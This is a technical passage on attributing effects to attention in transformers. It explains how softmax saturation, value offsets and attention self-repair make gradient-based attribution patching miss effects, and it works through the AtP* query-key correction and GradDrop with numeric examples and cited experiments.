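If every value vector contains the same component $b$, then every weight gradient $g_j = u \cdot v_j$ contains the same offset, $u \cdot b$. One source of $b$ is a bias term in the value transformation, which *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) includes in its description of attention. Because the weights sum to one, the head adds $b$ to its output wherever it attends. Removing the whole head would remove $b$, but no position deserves particular credit for it, because any other position would have supplied it too.

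A large offset can change the ranking of positions. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and $g = (0, 1, 0)$, only the second position has a nonzero weight attribution, 0.3. Adding 10 to every $g_j$ changes the attributions to 6, 3.3 and 1, so the first position now ranks highest. As the offset grows, $s_j g_j$ becomes nearly proportional to $s_j$, so the attribution ranks positions almost exactly as the raw attention weights do.

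### Removing the offset without losing the signal

Subtracting the weighted mean from the weight gradients removes the offset, but the centred attribution $s_j(g_j - \bar g)$ is exactly the score gradient, so it also vanishes under saturation. When one position has nearly all the weight, $\bar g$ nearly equals that position's gradient, and the subtraction removes the signal along with the offset.

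Comparing each position with the others avoids this. Let $m_j$ be the weighted mean of $g$ over all positions except $j$. Then $g_j - \bar g = (1 - s_j)(g_j - m_j)$, and therefore

$$s_j(g_j - m_j) = \frac{s_j(g_j - \bar g)}{1 - s_j}.$$

This has a direct causal meaning. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, derive the same expression for deleting a set $R$ of positions before the softmax. The deletion removes the attention to $R$ and gives it to the remaining positions in proportion to their weights. Adding up the two effects gives an estimated fall in the output of

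$$\frac{\sum_{j \in R} s_j (g_j - \bar g)}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} s_j}.$$

This formula accounts exactly for how the weights redistribute and linearizes only the step from the weights to the output. Its numerator is a sum of score gradients, which shrink when the head is saturated, and its denominator compensates for that shrinkage.

The table shows three interventions on the first position of the standard example. Setting a weight to zero has the same effect on the head's output as setting the value to zero for that query, so the first row also describes an intervention on values.

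| Intervention on position $j$ | Estimated fall in output | $g = (1,0,0)$ | $g = (11,10,10)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set its weight to zero and leave the others | $s_j g_j$ | 0.995 | 10.946 |
| Replace its value with the weighted mean of all values | $s_j(g_j - \bar g)$ | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| Delete its score | $s_j(g_j - \bar g)/(1 - s_j)$ | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Wahba and colleagues use the deletion estimate to find the attention heads through which a vision-language model uses an image when it produces a word. For each head, they delete only the image positions with positive score gradients, since positive and negative contributions could otherwise cancel. They measure the effect on the word's logit as read from the head's own layer. In each of six models, the estimates had a median rank correlation of at least 0.999 with the effects of exact deletion. This is a favourable test because the linear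 step only has to cover the rest of one layer and a normalization, while an estimate of the effect on the final output would also have to cover all the later layers.

The selected heads affected the final output. Blocking their attention to the image lowered the word's log-probability by 0.21 to 0.88 on one dataset and by 0.53 to 1.75 on another. Blocking random sets of the same number of heads changed it by at most 0.04. Sets chosen by total attention to the image had at most 37% of the selected heads' effect on average, so attention weights alone were a poor guide to which heads mattered.

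Wahba and colleagues use uncentred weight gradients for the heatmaps that show where each head attends, and they set negative gradients to zero. An offset can move a position's gradient across zero, so the heatmaps can still depend on the offset.

### Matching the choice to the question

Weight gradients suit questions about the information a head moved, such as which positions it came from. The gradient $g_j = u \cdot v_j$ doesn't pass through the softmax derivative, so saturation doesn't shrink it. For this reason, some backward rules stop at the weights and treat them as constants. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares one such rule with a rule that continues through the softmax. On short film-review sentences, the rule that stops at the weights agreed better with the effects of removing single words (correlations of 0.52 and 0.22),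 but on longer reviews the two nearly tied. Other methods average weight gradients while scaling the weights up from zero, so the weights sum to less than one until the last step.

An attribution that stops at the attention weights cannot explain why the head attended where it did. For example, if the analyst holds an induction head's attention weights fixed, the earlier head that supplies its keys gets no credit for guiding where the induction head attends. Score gradients continue to the queries and keys, and from there to the components that produced them. An analyst can also break a single score down into the query and key features that produced it.

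When two positions with the same value vector share all the attention, a near-zero score gradient correctly predicts the effect of changing one score. But patching the query may lower both scores at once and shift attention to other positions. Edin and colleagues therefore argue that the choice between individual and joint effects depends on the causal question, and that the analyst should estimate the joint effect if a perturbation would change several interacting scores.

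Patching a query that is the same on the clean and noise prompts has no effect, even if its head is important. Kramár and colleagues treat queries, keys, values and head outputs as separate nodes, including the outputs partly to cover this case. For queries and keys, their correction multiplies the full change in the attention weights by the gradients with respect to those weights. The weight changes sum to zero, which cancels the offset, and they are computed with the exact softmax rather than its flat derivative.

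An analyst can compute both kinds of attribution from one backward pass, because the weights $s$ and their gradients $g$ determine every quantity in the table. However, fused implementations such as FlashAttention do not store the full matrix of weights, so the analyst may have to switch to an ordinary implementation of attention.

### The 2019 dispute over attention weights

Many earlier papers presented maps of attention weights as explanations of a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice by comparing attention weights with the gradients of the output with respect to the input words, mainly in bidirectional recurrent networks followed by a single attention layer. The rank correlations were about 0.4 on sentences from film reviews and 0.1 on newsgroup posts. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlations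 rose to between 0.65 and 0.7 on both datasets.

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed these gradients, so the gradients covered only the value route. They also removed words one at a time, which lets the attention weights change, and the effects of this also correlated only weakly with the weights.

They then searched for different attention weights that left the prediction unchanged. For one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but weights that emphasized "was" gave nearly the same prediction. A possible reason, based on the offset algebra, is that a recurrent encoder can mix information from the whole text into every position, which makes the $g_j$ similar. Moving weight between positions with equal $g_j$ has no first-order effect. The higher correlations for the word-by-word encoder fit this explanation.

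Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, directly changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers. They found that larger weights were only a noisy predictor of larger effects on the output, and in many cases ranking the weights by gradient predicted these effects better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without using the parameters that normally compute them. The alternative weights still sum to one, so some set of scores could produce them, but a trained model might not. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only possible one.

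Their experiments narrowed the dispute. On two news datasets, models with uniform attention performed almost as well as models with learned attention (F1 scores of 0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942), so these datasets were poor tests of whether attention explains anything. They also gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the recurrent model's weights and 0.863 with uniform weights. It reached only 0.700 with adversarial weights, which came from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. On a medical dataset about anemia, however, the adversarial weights worked as well as the recurrent model's.

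*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned simple recurrent classifiers with one attention mechanism, whereas transformers have many. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention weights do correlate with feature importance. They tested in human studies whether showing people the weights increases their trust in and reliance on a model, and concluded that attention fails as an explanation even on these tasks.

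*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a more recent example from language models told not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it complied, so average attention weights could not distinguish failure from success.

### Weighting by the norm of the value vectors

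A raw attention weight does not reflect what the head reads from a position. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed multiplying each weight by the length of the position's value vector after the head's output matrix is applied, which gives $s_j \lVert W_O v_j \rVert$. They applied this measure to BERT, where earlier work had found large attention weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Separators contributed little by this measure, because their vectors were short where their weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This fits an earlier finding, which they cite, that changing the attention to separators hardly affects BERT's predictions.

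Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length, while the attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06).

The norm limits how large a weight attribution can be. If $p$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to what the head adds to the residual stream, then $g_j = p \cdot W_O v_j$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|s_j g_j| \le \lVert p \rVert \; s_j \lVert W_O v_j \rVert.$$

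A position with a small weighted norm therefore cannot have a large weight attribution unless $p$ is large. A large weighted norm doesn't guarantee an effect, because the vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the output. The norm needs no backward pass, but it ranks positions the same way for every output. It also depends on the offset, a component shared by all the values. Two positions can both have large norms mainly because of this component, even though moving attention from one to the other would barely change the output.

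## Recognising when the gradient misses an effect of attention

A score gradient near zero is often correct. Most positions in a long prompt barely influence a given head, so patching their scores changes little. The gradient is misleading when a patch moves the scores so far that the attention weights no longer respond as they did at the starting point. This can happen when a patch takes a head out of saturation, pushes one into it, or raises the score of a position that had almost no attention. The gradient can also vanish when no single weight dominates, because several positions with similar values share the attention and can replace one another.

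### A patch that breaks a saturated head

In the standard example, the true effect is −0.662 and the linear estimate is −0.029, about 22 times too small. Lowering the first score from 6 to 3 reduces its weight only from 0.995 to 0.909, and lowering it from 3 to 0 then reduces the weight to 0.333. So 87% of the fall happens in the second half of the change, where the slope is much steeper than at the start.

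A patched query can change all the scores at once. Suppose the noise query matches the second key instead of the first, so the scores change from (6, 0, 0) to (0, 6, 0). The first weight falls by 0.993, but the gradient estimate is −0.044, again about 22 times too small. This underestimate is the practical result of the vanishing query derivative in *Echo*.

Kramár and colleagues looked for such failures in Pythia-12B. Their clean prompt named Barcelona and asked for the country, and their noise prompt did the same with Beijing. They ranked every query, key, value and head output by its true patching effect and by its attribution patching estimate. Many nodes with large true effects ranked low by the estimate, and the worst cases were mostly queries and keys. For each query and key, they also recorded the largest change that patching it caused in any attention weight, and this change was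 large for many of the missed nodes.

This pattern is consistent with saturation but does not prove it, since a patch can also change the weights of an unsaturated head. The query-key correction provides better evidence. It computes the softmax exactly and keeps the rest of the estimate linear. Because it removed many of the false negatives, the linearized softmax must have caused those errors.

Some false negatives occur because a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. A small error in estimating either effect can then make the estimated total far too small. Kramár and colleagues found this in MLP neurons, including two whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. An analyst can't detect this problem from attention weights, so they should not attribute every missed component to the softmax.

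The plot covers one prompt pair, and all the experiments used Pythia models. The experiments compared ranks rather than sizes, so they do not show whether real estimates are too small by a factor of two or twenty.

### A patch that drives a head into saturation

In the reverse of the standard example, the scores start at (0, 0, 0) and the patch raises the first one to 6. The true effect is +0.662. The slope at the start is 0.222, so the estimate over six units is 1.33, twice the true effect. That estimate is also impossible, because it would raise the first weight from 0.333 to 1.667, and a weight cannot exceed 1.

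The next table compares the two directions for other score gaps. All numbers are absolute values.

| Score gap | True change | Estimate from the saturated end | Estimate from equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.335 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 0.631 | 0.136 | 0.889 |
| 6 | 0.662 | 0.029 | 1.333 |
| 8 | 0.666 | 0.005 | 1.778 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.0009 | 2.222 |

Both estimates are usable at a gap of 2. As the gap widens, the estimate from the saturated end shrinks almost exponentially, while the one from equal scores grows only linearly.

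Noising and denoising therefore make different errors on the same head. If the head is saturated only on the clean prompt, noising takes the gradient where the softmax is flat and misses the effect, while denoising takes it where the softmax is steep and exaggerates the effect. In Nanda's early test on GPT-2 small, query and key estimates followed the true effects well, but the test used denoising, so it was a poor test for heads that are saturated only on the clean prompt.

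Averaging the two estimates is unreliable. At a gap of 6 the average is 0.681, which happens to be close to the true value, but at a gap of 10 it is 1.11. The slope halfway between the two scores gives 0.494 at a gap of 6. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared gradients at the starting activation with gradients at the midpoint, using prompt pairs in both directions. The midpoint gradients estimated the mean patching effect better at most places inside their models.

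Kramár and colleagues found that their corrected method, AtP*, looked notably worse on indirect object identification in Pythia-12B when they measured the true effects by denoising. They had no satisfactory explanation. One possible cause is overshoot in the softmax of later heads, because AtP* still linearizes the softmax of every later head. Overshoot in the patched head's own softmax cannot be the cause, because AtP* computes that softmax exactly.

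### A position that matters only after a large change in its score

A position with almost no attention has an almost zero score gradient, because the gradient is proportional to its weight. It can still become important if its score rises far enough. When the other scores stay fixed, raising one score by $\delta$ multiplies the odds of its weight by $e^\delta$:

$$\frac{s_j'}{1 - s_j'} = e^{\delta}\, \frac{s_j}{1 - s_j}.$$

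A position that starts with weight $\alpha$ reaches a weight of one half when its score has risen by $\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, which is about $\log(1/\alpha)$ for small $\alpha$. The required rise is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01, 6.9 for 0.001 and 9.2 for 0.0001.

The second position in the standard example has a weight of 0.0025, so its threshold is 6.0. The table shows how this weight, taken as the output, changes as the position's own score rises.

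| Rise in score | True change in weight | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.497 | 0.015 |
| 9 | 0.950 | 0.022 |

Tanyel and Ayvaz use this threshold to explain why some interventions attract attention and others do not. Let $L = \log(1/\alpha)$ and let $\sigma$ be the logistic function. If the score rises by at least $L + t$, the new weight is at least $\sigma(t)$. If it rises by at most $L - t$, the new weight is at most $\sigma(-t - \log(1-\alpha))$, which is about $\sigma(-t)$ when $\alpha$ is small. For $t = 2$ and small $\alpha$, these bounds are about 0.88 and 0.12, so most of the change in weight happens within four units of score.

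They compare two ways of patching the residual stream at one position. One copies the whole state from another prompt, and the other copies only the part of it along a single learned direction. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two states and $b$ the gradient of the attention score with respect to the state. To first order, copying the whole state changes the score by $b \cdot \Delta$. Copying along a unit direction $d$ changes it by $(b \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$, which can be as large as

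$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(b \cdot \Delta + \lVert b \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert\big).$$

So even if the difference between the prompts does not change the head's score ($b \cdot \Delta = 0$), some direction raises the score by $\tfrac12 \lVert b \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert$. If this increase exceeds $L$, the head starts to attend to a position that it would ignore if we copied the whole state.

In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, reads a movie review. Copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while copying along the learned direction produced 86%. Holding all later attention patterns fixed reduced the learned direction's effect to 9% as well, so almost all of its extra effect depended on changes in those patterns.

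The threshold is exact once the change in score is known, but predicting which scores will cross it is harder. In this example, attention rose noticeably in a later block, not in the first block that read the patched state, which is the one their result describes. Across their experiments, the result predicted where effects would run through attention no better than simpler predictors did.

### Attention shared between similar values

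A head can have a near-zero score gradient at every important position even when no single position dominates. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, which give an output of 1. Removing either of the first two scores moves its attention to the other position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. They call this compensation "attention self-repair". Removing both scores moves the attention to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

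A real softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, but scores of 6, 6 and 0 give weights of 0.4994, 0.4994 and 0.0012. With the same values, lowering the first score to 0 reduces the output by only 0.0012. Lowering both large scores to 0 reduces it by 0.332, about 135 times the sum of the two separate effects. The linear estimate for the joint change is −0.0074, about 45 times too small.

Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient must be small in such cases. Choose a threshold $\varepsilon > 0$, and let $I$ be the set of positions with weights above it. Assume that all positions in $I$ have the same weight gradient. Then for every position $j$ in $I$,

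$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_j}\right| \le \varepsilon\, s_j \sum_{k \notin I} |g_j - g_k|.$$

The proof starts from the pairwise formula for the score gradient and splits its sum in two:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \in I,\, k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k) + s_j \sum_{k \notin I} s_k (g_j - g_k).$$

Every difference in the first sum is zero by assumption. Each weight $s_k$ in the second sum is at most $\varepsilon$. Taking absolute values gives the bound.

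Since $g_j = u \cdot v_j$, the assumption only requires the values to have the same component along $u$, the direction that affects the output. They can differ in other directions. If $I$ contains a single position, the assumption holds automatically, so the result also covers ordinary saturation.

The bound can be loose in long contexts, where hundreds of positions can each have a weight below 0.01 but together hold most of the attention. The score gradient may then not be small, even if the few positions above the threshold agree perfectly. The important quantity is the total weight outside $I$, which an analyst can read directly from the attention pattern.

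To find self-repair in real models, Edin and colleagues ranked all attention weights by $s_j g_j$ and kept the attention patterns that had at least one weight in the top 1% and at least two weights above 0.01. They counted a pattern as self-repair if the gradients for its weights above 0.01 were similar, with a standard deviation below a tenth of their mean. Every input contained such cases, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and dataset.

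These are a small share of all attention patterns. Llama-3.2 1B, one of the models Edin and colleagues tested, has 512 heads, so it computes about 172,000 patterns on a 336-token input, the average length in one of their datasets. The count also depends on the offset described in the previous section. Weight gradients of 1 and 0 fail the similarity test, but adding 10 to both makes them pass without changing the score gradients. Edin and colleagues intended the thresholds only to select cases to plot, so the count is a rough guide to how common self-repair is.

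Their ablation test avoids this problem because it measures actual changes in output. In the selected cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. They found similar results in other Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of up to three billion parameters, and when they removed three scores instead of two. Loosening the similarity threshold added cases with weaker self-repair, as the explanation predicts.

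The small score gradient correctly predicts the effect of changing one score, but the two scores can still matter together. Edin and colleagues compare this to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad in which either of two shots would kill the prisoner. Stopping only one soldier changes nothing, so neither appears responsible. Their method changes the softmax rule in the backward pass to approximate the joint effect.

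When a single noise query lowers both large scores, activation patching finds the full effect of 0.332, while attribution patching estimates 0.0074. The same applies to an earlier component that writes to both keys. It is hard to predict which scores such a component will change, because the number of paths from an early layer to a deep one grows exponentially with depth.

### How much this matters in present models

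In an online discussion in 2025, one participant named softmax saturation as the most notable case in which gradient attributions predictably fail. Another asked whether this happens in modern language models, since the attributions had worked well on the toy tasks people had tried, and thought that interpreting them was the harder problem. The first replied that the vanishing derivative is elementary but that they did not know how often it matters. They expected that a lot of interpretability work could be done where the linear approximation holds.

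How much an attribution loses by ignoring changes in attention depends on which component the analyst patches. In six models of up to about one billion parameters, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched whole residual-stream states at 18,221 combinations of layer and text region. Holding all later attention patterns fixed preserved 90% of the summed effect, so for patches of this kind, an attribution that ignored changes in attention would lose only about a tenth of the total. For queries and keys it would lose everything, because they affect the output only through the attention weights. The 90% is a total, and individual states can depend on attention much more.

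Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied models from five families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the downstream network's response, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. For MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the activation function with the curvature of the output metric as a whole. The output metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with only the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

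This is a good reason to doubt that repairing one function will repair the whole estimate. It is weaker evidence of how much the softmax matters, because the comparison used neurons and because the downstream network includes the softmax of every later head. If a patched neuron changes the queries of a saturated head ten layers later, Zhang and Wang would count the resulting error as downstream. They also propose a reliability score based on the second derivative, which can flag doubtful estimates whatever the source of the error.

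So saturation is a serious risk for queries, keys and the components that act through them, and usually a smaller one for whole residual-stream states. The models in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how often saturation occurs in the largest current models.

### Signs to check

An analyst can look for these failures without patching every component. The table applies three checks to small examples. The reverse estimate is the linear estimate of the effect of undoing the patch, using the gradient at the patched scores. It should be about the same size as the forward estimate, with the opposite sign.

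| Scores before and after | $g$ | Largest weight before | Largest change in a weight | Estimate | Reverse estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0) → (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.995 | 0.662 | −0.029 | +1.333 | −0.662 |
| (6, 0, 0) → (0, 6, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.995 | 0.993 | −0.044 | +0.029 | −0.993 |
| (6, 0, 0) → (6, 6, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.995 | 0.497 | +0.015 | −1.500 | +0.497 |
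| (6, 6, 0) → (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.499 | 0.332 | −0.007 | +1.333 | −0.332 |
| (6, 6, 0) → (0, 6, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.499 | 0.497 | −0.004 | +0.00004 | −0.001 |

If the largest attention weight is close to one on the prompt that supplies the gradient, all the softmax derivatives are small and the gradient may miss an effect. The estimate may still be right, because the patch may leave the head saturated on the same position. The gradient can also miss an effect when the largest weight is moderate. With scores of (6, 6, 0), the largest weight is only 0.499, but the gradient misses the joint effect of the two high scores. An analyst can recognise such a case by looking for a group of positions that hold nearly all the attention and have similar gradients with respect to their weights, and can then patch the query or remove the group's scores together.

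**Change in the weights.** If the clean and noise prompts have matching token positions, the analyst can subtract one attention pattern from the other. If the difference is large but the gradient estimate for the query or key is tiny, it is worth running a real patch. The difference between two full runs includes the effects of every earlier component, so a more precise check combines the noise query with the clean keys, or one noise key with the clean queries. For a position with a small weight $\alpha$, the analyst can compare the rise in its score with $\log(1/\alpha)$. A large change in the weights does not always matter. When the scores change from (6, 6, 0) to (0, 6, 0), half the attention moves to a position with the same value.

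**Noising against denoising.** Estimates of very different sizes in the two directions suggest that the slope changes between the two prompts. In a full model this is not certain, because the true effects can also differ when the rest of the network runs on another prompt. Patching the component in both directions settles the question. Similar estimates can also both be wrong. A head that attends firmly to one name on the clean prompt and to another on the noise prompt is saturated at both ends, as in the change from (6, 0, 0) to (0, 6, 0). Both estimates are then close to zero, and the problem is visible only in the change in the attention weights.

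## Recomputing the softmax for patched queries and keys

Plain attribution patching can miss important queries and keys because the softmax of a saturated head is nearly flat. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed an improved method, AtP*, that computes the new attention weights exactly and uses a gradient only for the rest of the model. They call this step the query-key (QK) fix. AtP* also includes GradDrop, to address estimates in which two large effects nearly cancel.

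### Patched queries

A query patch keeps the clean keys and replaces one query with its value from the noise prompt. The corrected estimate takes four steps.

1. Run the model on the noise prompt and store the queries.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store the keys and attention weights, and backpropagate from the metric to get the weight gradients.
3. Combine each noise query with the clean keys of its head and apply the softmax, which gives the patched weights $s'_j$.
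4. Subtract the clean weights and multiply the changes by the weight gradients:

$$\hat I_Q = \sum_j (s'_j - s_j)\, g_j.$$

Each position has its own query and row of attention weights, so one extra attention computation covers every query patch in the model.

In the standard example, suppose the noise query lowers the first score from 6 to 0. All three weights become 1/3, so they change by −0.662, 0.331 and 0.331. With $g = (1, 0, 0)$, the corrected estimate is −0.662, compared with −0.029 for the plain estimate. The corrected estimate equals the true effect because the output is itself an attention weight. The correction also works when a query patch changes several scores at once. If the scores change from (6, 6, 0) to (0, 0, 0) and the first two positions have equal values, the correction gives the full effect of −0.332, compared with −0.007 from the gradient.

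### Patched keys

Patching keys takes more computation than patching queries because many queries can attend to the same key. Patching the key at position $t$ changes one score for each of those queries, which changes that query's whole row of weights. With $T$ positions, the direct method recomputes up to $T$ weights for each of $T$ queries and repeats this for each of $T$ keys, so the work grows as $T^3$. At 1,024 tokens, that is about a billion weights per head, ignoring the mask.

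Kramár and colleagues reduce this to $T^2$ by using the fact that a key patch changes only one score per query. Take a single query and let the patch change the score of position $t$ by $\delta_t$. The exponentials of all the other scores stay the same, so the other weights keep their proportions and only share a different total. If the weight of position $t$ goes from $s_t$ to $s'_t$, every other weight becomes

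$$s'_k = s_k\, \frac{1 - s'_t}{1 - s_t}.$$

Subtracting the old weights shows that the whole row moves along a fixed direction:

$$s' - s = c_t\,(e_t - s), \qquad c_t = \frac{s'_t - s_t}{1 - s_t},$$

where $e_t$ is the one-hot vector, with a 1 at position $t$ and 0 elsewhere. The new weight follows from its odds, which the patch multiplies by $e^{\delta_t}$. This adds $\delta_t$ to the log-odds, so

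$$s'_t = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{s_t}{1 - s_t} + \delta_t\right).$$

Multiplying the change in the row by the weight gradients gives this query's contribution to the estimate:

$$(s' - s)^\top g = c_t\,(g_t - \bar g).$$

For each query, the weighted mean $\bar g$ is the same for every key, so the code computes it once. Each key then needs only a fixed number of operations. One matrix product of the clean queries with the noise keys gives all the changed scores, and the code sums the contributions of all queries to get the estimate for each key.

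In the standard example, the log-odds of the first position are $\log(0.9951/0.0049) = 5.307$. Lowering its score by 6 brings them to −0.693, and applying the logistic function gives a weight of 1/3. The factor $c_1$ is $-0.662/0.00493$, or about −134, and multiplying it by $g_1 - \bar g = 0.00493$ gives −0.662.

The gradient estimate for the same patch is $\delta_t s_t (g_t - \bar g)$. The correction therefore keeps the last factor and replaces $\delta_t s_t$, here −5.97, with $c_t$. Another way to write the corrected contribution is

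$$(s'_t - s_t)(g_t - m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is the weighted mean of the gradients at all the other positions. The change in one position's weight is multiplied by how much more useful that weight was there than elsewhere, and neither factor shrinks just because the head is saturated. When the patch lowers the score to minus infinity, $s'_t$ becomes zero and the expression turns into the estimate for deleting a position that *WISH* uses.

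Each key patch changes only one position, so recomputing the softmax does not reveal attention self-repair. When two positions with similar values share the attention, the corrected estimate for each key is tiny. This is correct for patching either key alone, but the sum of the two estimates does not give the effect of patching both together.

In many newer models, including Llama 3, several query heads share one set of keys. Patching a shared key changes the weights in all of those heads, so the sum has to include every query in the group.

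### Keeping the calculation stable

The log-odds formula fails numerically if the code takes it literally. Once a weight rounds to exactly 1, the denominator $1 - s_t$ is zero. For the position with the highest score, the published algorithm instead computes the log-odds from the scores,

$$a_t - \log \sum_{k \neq t} e^{a_k},$$

which is $6 - \log 2 = 5.307$ in the standard example. It obtains the patched weight as a logarithm as well, and uses separate formulas for rising and falling weights so that no exponential overflows.

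Rounding in the gradients also matters, because $c_1$ multiplies any error in $g_1 - \bar g$ by 134 in the standard example, and this factor grows with the score gap. Computing $\bar g$ in FP32, or using the form with $m_t$, avoids the problem.

Two tests can catch most mistakes in an implementation. On a short prompt, the fast key method should agree with the direct one, apart from rounding. Adding the same constant to all of a query's attention-weight gradients should leave every corrected estimate unchanged, because the weight changes sum to zero.

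### What the correction still approximates

The correction is exact up to the attention weights. From there to the output, it relies on ordinary gradients, which treat the MLP layers, the normalizations and the softmax of every later head as linear. Suppose the output $r$ of the head in the standard example feeds into a second head with scores $(6r, 0, 0)$, and the metric is the second head's first attention weight. Initially $r = 0.995$, so the second head is also saturated. The same patch lowers $r$ to 1/3 and changes the metric as follows.

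| Method | Change in the metric |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | −0.208 |
| Query-key correction | −0.020 |
| Plain attribution patching | −0.0009 |

The correction improves the estimate by a factor of 22, but the estimate is still about ten times too small because the second softmax is still approximated linearly. Zhang and Wang call local fixes such as AtP* incomplete because of this kind of downstream error.

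The correction also applies only when the patched node is a query or a key. A neuron, a value or a head output in an earlier layer affects later queries and keys through the residual stream, and its estimate still uses the flat derivative of every softmax on the way. In the indirect object identification circuit of GPT-2 small, the correction could recover the importance of a name mover's query, but it would not directly improve the estimate for the S-Inhibition head that changed this query. An experimenter who sees a large corrected effect at a query should therefore trace its input backwards, even if all the earlier components have low estimates.

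### GradDrop and cancelling effects

GradDrop is meant for components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is +0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is +0.01, a tenth of the true value.

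GradDrop breaks up such sums. For each layer $\ell$, it sets the gradient at that layer's output to zero during the backward pass, which removes every path that runs through the layer, and calculates a new estimate $\hat I_\ell(n)$ for every node. It then averages the absolute values over all $L$ layers:

$$\hat c(n) = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|.$$

The divisor is $L - 1$ because dropping the node's own layer always gives zero.

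Pythia-12B, the largest model in the experiments, has 36 layers. If the indirect effect in the example above runs through just one of them, dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.00. Dropping the node's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 34 gives 0.01. The result is $(1.00 + 0.34)/35 = 0.038$, nearly four times the original estimate but well below the true 0.10. The node moves up the ranking, but its score does not estimate the effect's size, and the absolute values have removed the sign.

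The separate estimates also help distinguish cancellation from saturation. With cancellation, at least one estimate is much larger than the total. If a query feeds a saturated head, all the estimates can be tiny, because the small softmax derivative multiplies every path from that query to the output. GradDrop cannot restore a gradient that the softmax has removed, and the query-key correction cannot separate a direct effect from an indirect one. AtP* combines the two methods by computing the changes in the attention weights once and multiplying them by the attention-weight gradients recomputed for each dropped layer.

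The query-key correction needs much less compute than GradDrop. It takes less than two forward passes for all queries and keys together, while GradDrop needs $L$ backward passes, or about half as many if the code reuses intermediate results. For Pythia-12B, GradDrop's backward passes are equivalent to 37 to 72 forward passes, counting each backward pass as two forward passes.

### The experiments of 2024

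Kramár and colleagues tested their methods on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated each head's query, key, value and output at each token position as a separate node, and studied MLP neurons in separate experiments. The metric was the negative log probability of the clean prompt's next token.

They used three prompt pairs. The first was the Barcelona and Beijing pair from the previous section. The second tested indirect object identification. Its clean prompt was "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which "Jessica" completes, and its noise prompt replaced the second "Michael" with "Ashley". The third paired two unrelated pieces of text from a training corpus, to test whether the method depends on carefully matched prompts.

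They also averaged over sets of prompts. For attention nodes, they built 120 indirect object pairs from six names. For neurons, they used 100 pairs that differed in whether the next word should be "a" or "an". They took the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so that positive and negative effects on different prompts would not cancel.

The main measure was the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the $K$ nodes with the largest true effects. This includes the passes used to compute the estimates, plus one for each node patched, in order of estimated effect, until all $K$ are found. The measure penalizes false negatives heavily. If nine of the ten most important nodes head the list and the tenth ranks 20,000th, finding all ten takes 20,000 patches, compared with 86,400 to patch every attention node in Pythia-12B on the 15-token indirect object prompt.

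Plain attribution patching already took less compute than all the alternatives tested, including patching nodes in random order and patching them in groups. The query-key correction improved it further for attention nodes. This correction accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives on the Barcelona pair, with a smaller contribution from GradDrop. Both attribution patching and AtP* were only somewhat less effective on the unrelated texts.

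Some important nodes still ranked low under AtP*. Kramár and colleagues measured the compute needed to find 90% of the top nodes instead of all of them, and concluded that the remaining false negatives were a small minority. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation usually depends on the particular pair.

These results support the correction more clearly than they support GradDrop. The correction takes little compute, we can see from the algebra why it works, and it removed errors of the kind it was designed to fix. GradDrop's benefit depends on how often effects cancel and how much missing a node would matter.

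### Recommendations by type of node

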